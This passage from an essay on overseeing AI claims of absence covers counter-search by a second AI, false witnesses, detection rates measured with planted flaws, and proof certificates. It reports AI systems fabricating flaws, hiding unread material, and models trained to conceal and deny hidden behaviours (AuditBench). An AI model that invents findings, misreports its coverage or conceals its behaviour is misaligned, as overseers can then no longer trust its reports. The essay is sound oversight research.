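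Mathematicians came to think that Connes's original conjecture was too broad, and in 2023 Houdayer formulated a narrower version, for groups called higher rank lattices. Zhou claims to disprove only the original. The rewording was honest because the narrower version has its own wording and date and can be tested separately, without claiming that Connes meant it all along.

### When the witness is a method

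To refute "no method works", the searcher must provide a working procedure that other people can run without the searcher's help. If the claim is about opening a drawer, for example, a video of the open drawer isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many attempts failed first or whether somebody loosened the drawer between attempts.

The main worry is that a claimed counterexample succeeded by luck. If a searcher writes twenty programs that each open the drawer one time in five, and runs each program once, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, even though none of the programs is reliable. The searcher should therefore commit to one program, and somebody else should run it from fresh starting positions and count every failure. The held-out trials in Sun and colleagues' robot study served this purpose.

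The number of successes needed to refute a claim depends on the claim. Refuting "no method works reliably" requires a success rate, such as the 80 per cent that Sun and colleagues used. A single success refutes "no method can ever work", as long as the judge can rule out other causes of that success.

An independent replication should stay within the tools, time and cost that the claim allowed, and should measure success with something other than the procedure's own report. If the procedure relies on a language model, the replicator has to run it many times. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis and found that the output can differ even between runs with identical settings.

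The replicator only has to check that the method works, not the searcher's explanation of why it works, which makes this easier than most scientific replication. A failure is harder to interpret than a success because the replicator may have misread the instructions, so it makes sense to run the searcher's own code first. If that code works but a version rewritten from the description does not, the description leaves something out, and the method is still a valid counterexample.

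The judge must also ask whose inability the claim was about. If Qwen3.8-27B says that a drawer cannot be opened, any program that opens it refutes the claim, whoever wrote the program. But if the claim is that Qwen3.8-27B cannot find a way to open the drawer unaided, a program by Claude Opus 5.5 does not refute it. Qwen3.8-27B's successes with Opus 5.5's library don't refute it either, because that library contained code sketches.

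### When the witness is an effect

Checking an effect can take as much work as finding it. The judge can recalculate a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) in seconds. But that only confirms the arithmetic for the analysis the searcher submitted, and the searcher may have tried many others first.

If there is no real effect, a test at the 5 per cent level comes out negative 95 per cent of the time. If a searcher runs 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the chance will usually be lower than for independent tests, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

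The judge could ask for a stricter threshold. With 100 tests, a threshold of 0.05 per cent for each test keeps the overall chance of a false positive just below 5 per cent. This only works if the judge knows that there were 100 tests. It also makes real effects harder to detect, so the searcher would need about 2.4 times as much data to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

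Even an honest searcher can end up with many analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave each AI analyst a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and varied the underlying model and the framing of the prompt. Effect sizes and p-values varied widely on all three datasets, and the verdict on the hypothesis often reversed from one run to another. The analysts had chosen different control variables, regression methods, and ways of calculating standard errors and pooling the years.

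*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found a similar spread among 150 Claude Code agents. The agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one S&P 500 fund, and disagreed much as human teams do. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* found variation even between identical runs, so a searcher could get a new analysis just by running again, and each rerun would be another test even if nobody counted it.

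Asking a reviewer to read the winning analysis won't solve this. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), summarising work by Bertran and colleagues, reports that the choice of model and of persona in the prompt shifted the results even among methodologically sound runs. An independent AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of the reports. A judge that sees only a sound report can't tell whether it was selected for its result. These papers measure how much analysts differ, and a searcher rewarded in training for finding effects might exploit those differences more.

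The claimant and the overseer should first agree on the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose the claim is that a change to a program raises its error rate by no more than one percentage point. With 100,000 cases in each group, an increase from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.04 to 0.56 points, all below one point, so the result is consistent with the claim. The result would refute the claim only if the whole interval were above one point.

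The searcher should also register its analysis before it sees the data that will decide the claim. A written plan may be too vague, so it is safer to register a finished script that the judge can run without making further decisions. *ForkSCOPE* reports that Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions with a fixed list of analytical choices, and that about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit the list. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

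Then the judge runs the script on data that the searcher has never seen. The searcher can try as many analyses as it likes on its own half of the data, because a false effect has only a 5 per cent chance of passing one test on the other half. This protection weakens with each new candidate the searcher submits. If it submits 20 false effects and the judge tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The judge should therefore limit the number of attempts or tighten the threshold to allow for them. It should also collect new data if it can, because both halves of an old dataset share any fault in how it was collected.

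The searcher could also report everything. *When AI Analysts Disagree* suggests that agents could list every defensible analysis, run them all, and use the results to judge how robust a conclusion is. If five analyses out of a hundred find an effect, that is about what chance would produce. Somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and that shouldn't be an AI biased toward a particular answer.

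### Invented flaws

Rewarding a searcher for every refutation gives it an incentive to report flaws that aren't there. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 2 of Yang and Wang's 30 valid mechanics problems when the answer format included the type of defect. This gives a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect, although the model wasn't rewarded for finding flaws.

A false alarm rate of two in thirty can produce more false reports than real ones when true claims greatly outnumber false ones. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 claims of absence, of which 50 are false. A searcher that catches all 50 and raises a false alarm on two in thirty of the other 950 will report about 113 flaws, of which 63 will be imaginary. The share of imaginary flaws rises as claimants get more reliable. In the planning study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, declarations that a problem was unsolvable were nearly always right,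 so a searcher would have had far more chances to make up a refutation than to find a real one.

False alarms also take much longer to answer than to make. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a case with a human critic. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had produced largely with Claude. A critic claimed the same day to have found a potentially fatal flaw, though just running the code through Lean took hours. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library, declared their full confidence in the proof. By then, accounts with large followings had spread the objection, and the critic persisted.

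The usual reply is that the searcher can be rewarded only for a specific counterexample that passes the judge's check. For example, the Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros in a region where they could conceivably lie, so a searcher would have to produce such a zero to earn the reward. If the claim were instead that a program has no bugs, the searcher would earn nothing for pointing to a suspicious stretch of code.

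I find this reply convincing for arithmetic and for programs, where a false witness almost never survives the check.

A claimed counterexample refutes the claim less reliably when it is a statistical effect, because one in twenty false effects will pass a confirmation test at the 5 per cent level. If submissions are free, the searcher gains on average by submitting false effects. Charging for each rejected submission removes this incentive once the charge exceeds about 5.3 per cent of the reward (0.05/0.95), because a false effect earns the reward 5 per cent of the time and incurs the charge the other 95 per cent.

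The rule also gives the searcher no reason to report a real gap in an argument unless it has found a counterexample. The faulty proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime had such a gap, but a searcher that noticed it and stopped before reaching n = 40 would have received no reward. The overseer can still collect these objections without rewarding them, and use them to decide where to search next.

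## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a claim of absence is true, a counter-search will find nothing, as long as the judge rejects false witnesses. But a search may also find nothing when the claim is false, because the searcher can miss the witness. The less likely the searcher was to miss an existing witness, the more an empty search supports the claim.

### The probability that a witness still exists

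Let p be the probability, before the search, that a witness exists. Let s be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds a witness if there is one. An empty search can come about in two ways. Either a witness exists and the searcher misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or no witness exists, which has probability 1 − p. (This assumes no false finds, so a search for something that isn't there always ends empty.) The probability that a witness exists after an empty search is the share of missed witnesses in that total:

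p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 claims that something does not exist, half of them false, and a searcher that refutes 80 per cent of false claims (s = 0.8). The searcher refutes 400 of the 500 false claims and finds nothing for the other 100. It also finds nothing for the 500 true claims. So in 100 of the 600 empty searches, or about 17 per cent, the claim is false.

| Detection probability s | Left over if p = 0.1 | Left over if p = 0.5 | Left over if p = 0.9 |
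|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The value of p depends on the claimant's track record and the subject. It was low for the planning models, which were nearly always right when they declared a problem unsolvable. For the robot agent, whose claims of impossibility were nearly all false, p might be 0.95. If a search with s = 0.95 then found nothing, there would still be about an even chance that a working method exists.

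An empty search multiplies the odds that a witness exists by 1 − s, whatever p is. People who disagree about p can therefore agree on what the search contributed, as long as they agree on s. The empty result doesn't help them settle s, because a searcher that crashed at the first step and a flawless searcher testing a true claim both return nothing.

Experts can badly misjudge s, as the search for Air France flight 447 shows. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders but heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) applied the same rule to every possible location of the wreck. They knew that detection estimates from manufacturers and operators "tend to be optimistic", so they capped the chance of hearing a working beacon at 0.9. Allowing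 for beacons destroyed in the crash lowered s to 0.77.

Even this was far too high, because both beacons had apparently failed. The ships had thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons and drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week.

### Measuring the detection probability with planted witnesses

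An overseer can estimate s by hiding known witnesses and counting how many the searcher finds. For a claim about code, it can insert bugs. For a claim that no method works, it can include tasks for which it has a working program and withhold the program from the searcher. For a claim of no effect, it can add an effect of known size to the data.

If the searcher finds 18 of 20 planted witnesses, the estimate of s is 0.9, but because the sample is small, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.68 to about 0.99. With p = 0.5, the chance that a witness exists after an empty search is 9 per cent if s is 0.9, 24 per cent if s is 0.68, and 1 per cent if s is 0.99.

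A perfect score doesn't remove the uncertainty either. If the searcher finds 20 out of 20, the lower end of the interval is 0.83, which leaves a 14 per cent chance that the item exists when the search finds nothing. To lower this pessimistic figure to 5 per cent, the searcher would have to find 69 out of 69.

None of the AI studies that follow hid counterexamples to an AI's own claim that something does not exist. They come from code review, document checking and model auditing, so they are only indirect evidence about counter-search, though they measure in the same way.

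Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, come closest to a clean measurement. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, made 24 copies, and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws, and it could only request predictions.

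The second AI found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs carried no more information than 24, and the 95 per cent interval is 80 to 99 per cent. If Liu and Yang had treated the runs as independent, the lower end would have been about 88 per cent. With p = 0.5, the pessimistic estimate of the chance that a flaw exists despite an empty search is 17 per cent using the correct interval and 10 per cent using the wrong one. An overseer who wants a tighter estimate needs more planted flaws, because more runs on the same ones would not help.

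The study also tests the assumption that the searcher makes no false finds. On the eight clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Most reports that failed the study's check described real but small problems, though 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the checking program couldn't find in the model. A searcher like this rarely reports finding nothing, so the judge has to check each report before anyone can call the search empty.

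### Are planted witnesses like real ones?

The estimate of s applies to real witnesses only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and often they are harder to find.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared real and artificial bugs in the same 42 designs, written in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Each design had one version with a real bug, made by a language model that was trying to write a correct module, and one with an artificial bug, made by changing a single operator. Twelve language models reviewed the modules and had to say whether each one met its specification. In 504 reviews of each type, they missed 28 real bugs and 9 artificial ones. With p = 0.5, the miss rate for real bugs leaves a 5.3 per cent chance of a bug after an empty search, whereas the rate for artificial bugs would suggest 1.8 per cent. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator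 stands out, while a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right.

Some plants are easy to spot. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found that an existing benchmark, DebugBench, includes bugs with the comment "Here is the bug" beside them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns of subtler clues, such as a sudden change of style where someone has inserted a flaw. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates its planted machine-learning bugs for realism from 1 to 5, where 1 is open sabotage with an invented justification and 5 looks like an honest mistake. An overseer could rate its plants in the same way and calculate s from only the realistic ones. It could also mix plants with real past witnesses and ask another model to pick out the plants. If that model does better than chance, the searcher might also be able to tell them apart.

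The size and kind of flaw also matter. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and the only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed in all three runs was the smallest of the eight reversals. *EngTrace* (2025) planted defects in engineering solutions, including 60 wrong rules or formulas. None of the four AI judges labelled more than about a third of these 60 as errors, and the paper's automatic checks caught none, since no number had changed. The reverse happened in *From Prose to Properties* (2026), where an automatic checker found all 553 faults planted in recorded evidence for research claims, and two AI judges found 62 and 58 per cent. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular method and kind of fault.

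An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses per run. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. But with chat alone, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to give in to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If each of these two behaviours had a 50 per cent chance of being present before the audit, finding nothing would reduce that chance to 6 per cent for the concern for animal welfare and 42 per cent for the tendency to give in. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours put in by narrow training may be easier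 to find than ones that arise naturally.

The amount of material matters too. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in documents and asked a language model to find them. The model found 50 per cent of the errors when given one document at a time, 60 per cent in small batches (a difference too small to mean much in their sample) and 2.8 per cent in large batches. In the large batches, it invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in no document, and did not report that it had left documents unread. An overseer who measures s on short files and then has the searcher go through a whole archive could overestimate s by a factor of about twenty.

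Plants can also make a searcher look better or worse than it is for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to find. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 per cent of the bugs in Mahmud's main test, but it also rejected 59 per cent of the correct modules. A searcher that objects to everything will "find" every plant, so a find should count only if the report identifies the planted flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called 74 per cent of the buggy modules buggy but gave the right reason for only 41 per cent. A plant that contains no real flaw can make a searcher look worse. Six of Mahmud's supposedly buggy modules actually worked, and they accounted for half of all the misses before he removed them. The overseer should therefore check its plants as it would any other witness.

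One way around artificial plants is to use witnesses that arose naturally and that somebody has already verified. The REFUTE benchmark of incorrect contest programs, which comes from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), does this. The leading models of early 2025 could solve nearly half of the contest problems, but did much worse at finding inputs that exposed the subtly wrong programs. That result is old for this field. It is still a warning against inferring s from a model's general ability in a subject. (Public witnesses have their own drawback, because the searcher may have met them in training.)

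### Searching again with the same model

If one run finds a witness with probability q, the chance that k runs all miss it is (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.3, ten runs would all miss about 2.8 per cent of the time, so s would be about 0.97. The formula holds only if the runs are independent and every witness is equally hard to find.

In the beacon search, Stone and colleagues reduced a location's weight again each time a ship's path passed within range, as if the passes were independent. But a dead beacon is silent on every pass, so the passes were not independent. Suppose the two beacons fail together with probability 0.2, and a ship hears a working one 90 per cent of the time. One pass misses with probability 0.28. Two passes both miss with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1², or about 0.21, whereas treating them as independent gives 0.28², or about 0.08.

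Language models repeat their mistakes in much the same way. Mahmud had three commercial models each review every module five times, with some randomness in the sampling. Each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93 to 94 per cent of modules, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy.

Independent runs can still mislead if some witnesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose a witness is equally likely to be easy, so that each run finds it 58 per cent of the time, or hard, so that each run finds it 2 per cent of the time. The average is 30 per cent, as before. With p = 0.5, the probability that a witness exists after k empty runs is:

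| Empty runs | Simple formula, q = 0.3 | Easy and hard witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 3% | 29% |
| 50 | less than 0.00001% | 15% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 6% |

The searcher would almost certainly have found an easy witness in ten runs, so any witness it missed in all ten is hard to find. An eleventh run has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it, not 30 per cent. A different searcher might do better on hard witnesses.

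*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling, works out the general case for problems that a language model has failed to solve n times. Each failure shifts the remaining set towards hard problems, because a problem with success rate q remains unsolved after n attempts with probability (1 − q)^n. If the success rates follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n). If every value of q is equally likely (α = β = 1), the chance of ten misses is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Putting the average q of 0.5 into (1 − q)^n wrongly gives about 0.1 per cent.

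Misses therefore fall much more slowly over a long search than the simple formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average failure rate over a set of problems follows a power law when enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which, if the density of success rates q near zero is Cq^(b − 1), the share of problems still unsolved after k runs approaches CΓ(b)k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. With b = 0.5, halving the misses takes four times as many runs, whereas under the simple formula with q = 0.3 it takes only two more runs.

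*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that an overseer can't use ten runs on each planted witness to calculate what a thousand would achieve without further assumptions. Results from n runs per problem do not determine the success rate at more than n runs, however many problems there are, because they contain too little information about the hardest ones. The safest course is to give each plant as many runs as the real search. To save money, the overseer can follow *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) and spend most of the runs on the plants that the searcher finds hardest. An easy plant's exact success rate matters little, because over many runs the searcher will almost certainly find it whether the rate per run is 25 or 75 per cent.

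In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 open mathematical conjectures at random from recent papers and asked a model to prove or refute each one. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed counterexamples to 49 and left 118 unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried those 118 and proposed counterexamples to 15, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest and proposed counterexamples to 6. The later models therefore proposed counterexamples to 21 of the 118 conjectures that the first had left unresolved. If all 70 proposed counterexamples are correct, the first model refuted at most 70 per cent of the refutable conjectures in the sample.

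Each pass used a stronger model that could read earlier attempts, yet the yield fell from 25 per cent of the conjectures tried to 13 and then 7 per cent. Part of the fall is inevitable, because true conjectures have no counterexamples and make up a growing share of what remains. But the counterexamples also seem to have become harder to find. Of those from the first two passes that survived an AI review, about 60 per cent were ones that a specialist would have on a standard list to try. Those from the third pass usually needed less obvious changes or longer arguments. No expert checked any of the 70 counterexamples, and some exploited the lack of a condition that the conjecture's author had probably forgotten to write down.

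In some cases, as with the five weaker robot models, even thousands of repeats find nothing.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for passing a test to count as evidence for a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, then with high probability it "would not have passed the test so well." Mayo (2004) had already applied this idea to absence in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, where she says a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present.

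An empty search always agrees with a claim of absence, so whether it is a severe test depends on the second requirement, that s be high. A searcher with s = 0.2 would fail to refute a false claim four times out of five, so a claim that survives its search hasn't passed a severe test. Years of failed attempts don't make a test severe on their own either, as the overturning of long-standing conjectures in 2026 shows.

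The claim that no witness exists can be highly probable after an empty search even if the search was not a severe test of it. If p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, an empty search lowers the chance that a witness exists only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes between claims that are well tested and claims that are highly probable, and this one is only the latter. An overseer needs only s to judge whether the searcher did a useful job, but to decide whether to rely on the claim it needs the probability, which also depends on p.

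For claims of no effect, s is what statisticians call power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Mayo points out that a non-significant result is evidence that no meaningful effect exists if the test had high power to detect one. Suppose a claimant says that a change to a program does not raise its 10 per cent error rate by a full percentage point. With 1,000 cases in each group, a test at the 5 per cent level has about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a one-point rise, so "no significant difference" means very little. With 20,000 in each group the chance is about 90 per cent. (Since such a test also gives false positives, the 1 − p in the formula becomes 0.95(1 − p). This barely changes the answer.)

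*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to calculate how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were false. The same objection applies to counter-search, because "a witness exists" covers both easy and hard witnesses, and s differs between them. The practical answer is to state severity for a particular class of witness. For Euler's formula, the forty trials were the most severe test possible of the claim up to n = 39, but they did not test the unlimited claim at all.

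Mayo and many Bayesians have long disagreed about the stopping rule. She holds that the strength of evidence depends on what the experimenter would have done if the data had come out differently, while they hold that only the data matter. An earlier critic, Corey Yanofsky, complained in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that she never worked out how early stopping affects her own measure of severity.

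Much of the dispute does not matter when a search finds nothing. If the judge knows about every run and none found anything, both sides can use s. But the stopping rule still affects s, because a searcher that may quit when the search looks hopeless will miss witnesses it would have found with its full budget. The overseer should therefore measure s under the stopping rule used in the real search.

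Unreported runs do more harm. Suppose that five independent searchers, each with s = 0.8, look for a witness against a false claim, and the claimant reports only a search that found nothing. At least one of the five will miss the witness 67 per cent of the time, so the whole process exposes the false claim only 33 per cent of the time, although the reported search had s = 0.8. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) notes that Mayo's account requires an audit of the whole testing process for this reason, including the unreported parts.

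### What a report of an empty search should contain

A reader who has only the sentence "the searcher found no counterexample" cannot estimate s. The report has to supply what the estimate needs. For a claim that no input makes a certain function return a wrong value, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Range covered | All text inputs up to 1,000 characters; no simultaneous calls |
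| Budget | Ten runs of eight hours, two of which crashed in the first hour |
| Methods | Random inputs, inputs built from a reading of the code, and a check against an older version |
| Detection rate | 18 of 20 planted bugs (95% interval 0.68 to 0.99), with ten runs for each plant |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first verified witness or after eight hours |

The description of what was searched should also list what the searcher left out, since an empty search is no evidence about material it didn't cover. This description should come from logs kept by the surrounding system, because a model's own account may be wrong. The model that invented a telepathic squirrel, for example, would have been an unreliable source for how many documents it had read.

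The budget should give the number of runs and the time or money spent on each, with crashed runs counted separately. Costs vary widely, so a reader would want to know whether an empty search of a conjecture cost one dollar or ten thousand. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the median attempt cost between about $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass. The list of methods lets somebody else try a different one. It should name the model and its tools, because a detection rate measured on one model does not carry over to its successor.

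The report should give the most detail on the detection rate, including where the plants came from, how realistic they were, and how many of each kind the searcher found. In the example, if the two missed bugs were the only two that depended on unusual characters, the overall rate of 0.9 would be wrong for bugs of that kind, and the next search should start with them. The report should also list every other search of the same claim, including any that the overseer abandoned. Anyone who later learns that the plants were too easy to find can then put a lower s into the formula without repeating the search.

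## Why one side's search is harder than the other's

The searcher in the example report above worked for more than 64 hours to test a claim that takes one sentence to make. A search asymmetry is any such difference in the resources, knowledge or abilities the two sides need. Four such asymmetries matter for claims of absence, and they favour different sides.

| Asymmetry | What differs | Side it favours |
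|---|---|---|
| Logical | One witness refutes the claim, but a proof must exclude every case | The searcher, if the claim is false and the judge can check the witness |
| Cost | Making the claim is free, but searching is not | The claimant |
| Information | The claimant knows where it looked, and may know where a witness is | The claimant |
| Ability | One model is better at finding witnesses | Whichever model is better |

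The logical advantage shrinks when the witness is hard to check. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. A number that entered a loop that doesn't include 1 would be an easy witness to check, because the judge could follow the loop. A number whose sequence grew forever would also refute the conjecture, but the searcher would need a proof, because no amount of calculation could confirm that the sequence never comes back down.

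Cost matters most when there are many claims. A model can write a thousand claims that something does not exist for a few dollars, but testing each one with a $300 search (the budget in one of the studies below) would cost $300,000 in total.

The makers of REFUTE, the benchmark of incorrect contest programs, came across a neat case of unequal information. *Can Language Models Falsify?* reports that 21 of their candidate programs contained a deliberate trap and gave a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. The programmers may have wanted to exploit the points that contestants earn for breaking each other's code. The programmer knows the number. If it could be any of a billion values, a searcher that tries a million at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. But the trap is obvious to anyone who reads the code, so this advantage disappears if the claimant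 has to hand over the program. (A claimant can hide a weak step much better in a long argument, a problem that comes up again with debate.)

### Making the claimant prove the absence

An overseer can require the first AI to support any claim of absence with a proof that a program can check. The judge then runs the checker, so the second AI doesn't have to search the whole range. Computer scientists have developed this method furthest for claims that a logical formula has no solution.

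Here is a small example. The claim is that nobody can colour the numbers 1 to 5 red and blue so that a, b and c never share a colour when a + b = c (a and b may be equal). A searcher could try all 32 colourings, but a proof is shorter:

- Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
- So 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
- So 5 must be blue, because 1 + 4 = 5.
- Now 3 can't be red, because 1 + 3 = 4, and can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

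If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped, so no valid colouring exists. To give the problem to a computer, one writes a formula with a true-or-false variable for each number (true for red) and two conditions for each sum: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. The solutions of the formula are exactly the valid colourings.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem replaces a + b = c with a² + b² = c² and asks for a colouring of all the positive whole numbers. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all share a colour, because 9 + 16 = 25. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such colouring exists. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7824 but not for those up to 7825, and proving that none exists up to 7825 means excluding about 3.6 × 10²³⁵⁵ possibilities.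 Here a finite range happens to settle the infinite one, since any colouring of all the numbers would include a colouring of the first 7825.

A valid colouring up to 7824 fits into 978 bytes, at one bit per number. The proof that no valid colouring exists up to 7825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. The previous record for a proof was 13 gigabytes, according to UT Austin. This example shows the logical asymmetry clearly because the two claims differ by only one number.

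Heule and colleagues had their solver split the problem into a huge number of cases by fixing the colours of well-chosen numbers, and solve each case separately. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The solver also recorded the conditions it derived. A checking program confirms, line by line, that adding each new condition could not turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. The last line is a contradiction, so the original formula had no solution.

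This proof is far too long for a person to check by reading (*Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read*, 2016). Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof, and Futurism's *World's Largest Math Proof Solved. And It Takes Up 200 Terabytes* puts the processor time for rebuilding and checking it at about 30,000 hours. Finding the proof took about 38,400 core-hours, so checking it saves the judge very little computing, but the judge needs no mathematical ability and doesn't have to trust the claimant.

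A second AI is still useful when such a proof exists, because the formula, like a Lean statement, might not match the claim. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp used the proof assistant Coq to rule out such a mismatch. They stated the original problem in Coq, related its solutions to the formula's, and checked the symmetry shortcuts that Heule and colleagues had taken. Swapping the colours in the small example is a shortcut of this kind. It is sound because the rule treats red and blue alike, but it would be a mistake if the rule applied only to red. According to the University of Southern Denmark's page on the project, the formal version also covers the split into cases, which produced 1,000,001 formulas.

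But an overseer can't demand such a proof for every claim. Most specialists think some unsolvable formulas have no reasonably short proof that they are unsolvable, though nobody knows for sure, so a claimant that fails to supply a proof may still be right. Many claims also have no precise logical form. One can write a formula for "no input makes this function return a wrong value", but not for "no training recipe will fix this model", unless somebody first lists all the recipes.

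### What a search record can replace

Without a proof, the claimant can offer a search record, or a coverage map that divides the range into parts and shows which parts it searched and how. A complete map is as good as a proof if the range is small and finite and the judge can rerun every case, as with the forty values of Euler's formula, but no map can replace a proof when the range is unlimited. For example, computers have checked the Collatz rule for every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and the conjecture is still open.

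If the range is finite but too large to rerun, the judge can rerun a sample. Suppose the record lists a million cases and the judge repeats 300 at random. If the claimant invented 1 per cent of the entries, the judge will catch at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If the claimant falsified a single entry, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent. A dishonest claimant that knows which case is the witness needs to falsify only that entry. Spot checks can therefore show that a record is mostly genuine, but they can't replace a search for the witness.

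A map also covers only the methods its author thought of. Contest organisers write tests to catch the ways a program might fail, yet some of the incorrect programs in REFUTE passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant found an input that broke them. In the robot study, a map of every attempt to span a wide bowl with the gripper would not have included pinching the bowl's rim.

There is evidence that apparent progress in a record is a poor guide to how close the claimant came. When Jenne and colleagues had three models attempt 200 conjectures in turn, the unresolved attempts often seemed close to a solution. The median attempt contained between five and eight statements with proofs, depending on the pass. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of such statements predicted whether the next model would succeed. Some of the apparent progress may also have been wrong.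 According to one response in the last pass, an inequality from the previous attempt was false.

In the same study, the second model received a record of the earlier attempt, with sensible instructions to treat the record as "untrusted research notes", to verify anything it relied on, and not to adopt the earlier verdict.

### How well models refute

A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily refute a wrong solution to it. REFUTE, from February 2025, is the best-known measurement of this gap. Its makers took 647 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and chose one incorrect program for each suitable problem, giving priority to programs that had passed all the organisers' tests. They removed 58 that random inputs broke within a minute, which left 324. Given the problem and the incorrect program, the model had to write code that printed an input on which the program failed.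 A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and then compared the program's output with that of a correct solution.

The best of the five models, o3-mini, broke 8.6 per cent of the programs from a plain prompt and 8.9 per cent after seeing three worked examples. Its contest rating implied it could solve about 49 per cent of the problems from scratch. The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. The 49 per cent is estimated from the rating, not measured, and the benchmark's makers deliberately picked programs that were hard to break.

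Two follow-up tests suggest what limited the models' scores. In the first, showing o3-mini a correct program raised its score only to 9.3 per cent, so knowing the right answer was not enough. In the second, models wrote a random search that compared the incorrect program with a simple, slow solution, which they also had to write. Most of the false counterexamples came from mistakes in that slow solution. When DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, could use the true solution for the comparison, its score rose from 4.0 to 15.1 per cent, higher than any other result in the study. An overseer should therefore let the searcher use the judge's checker during the search wherever possible, not just at the end.

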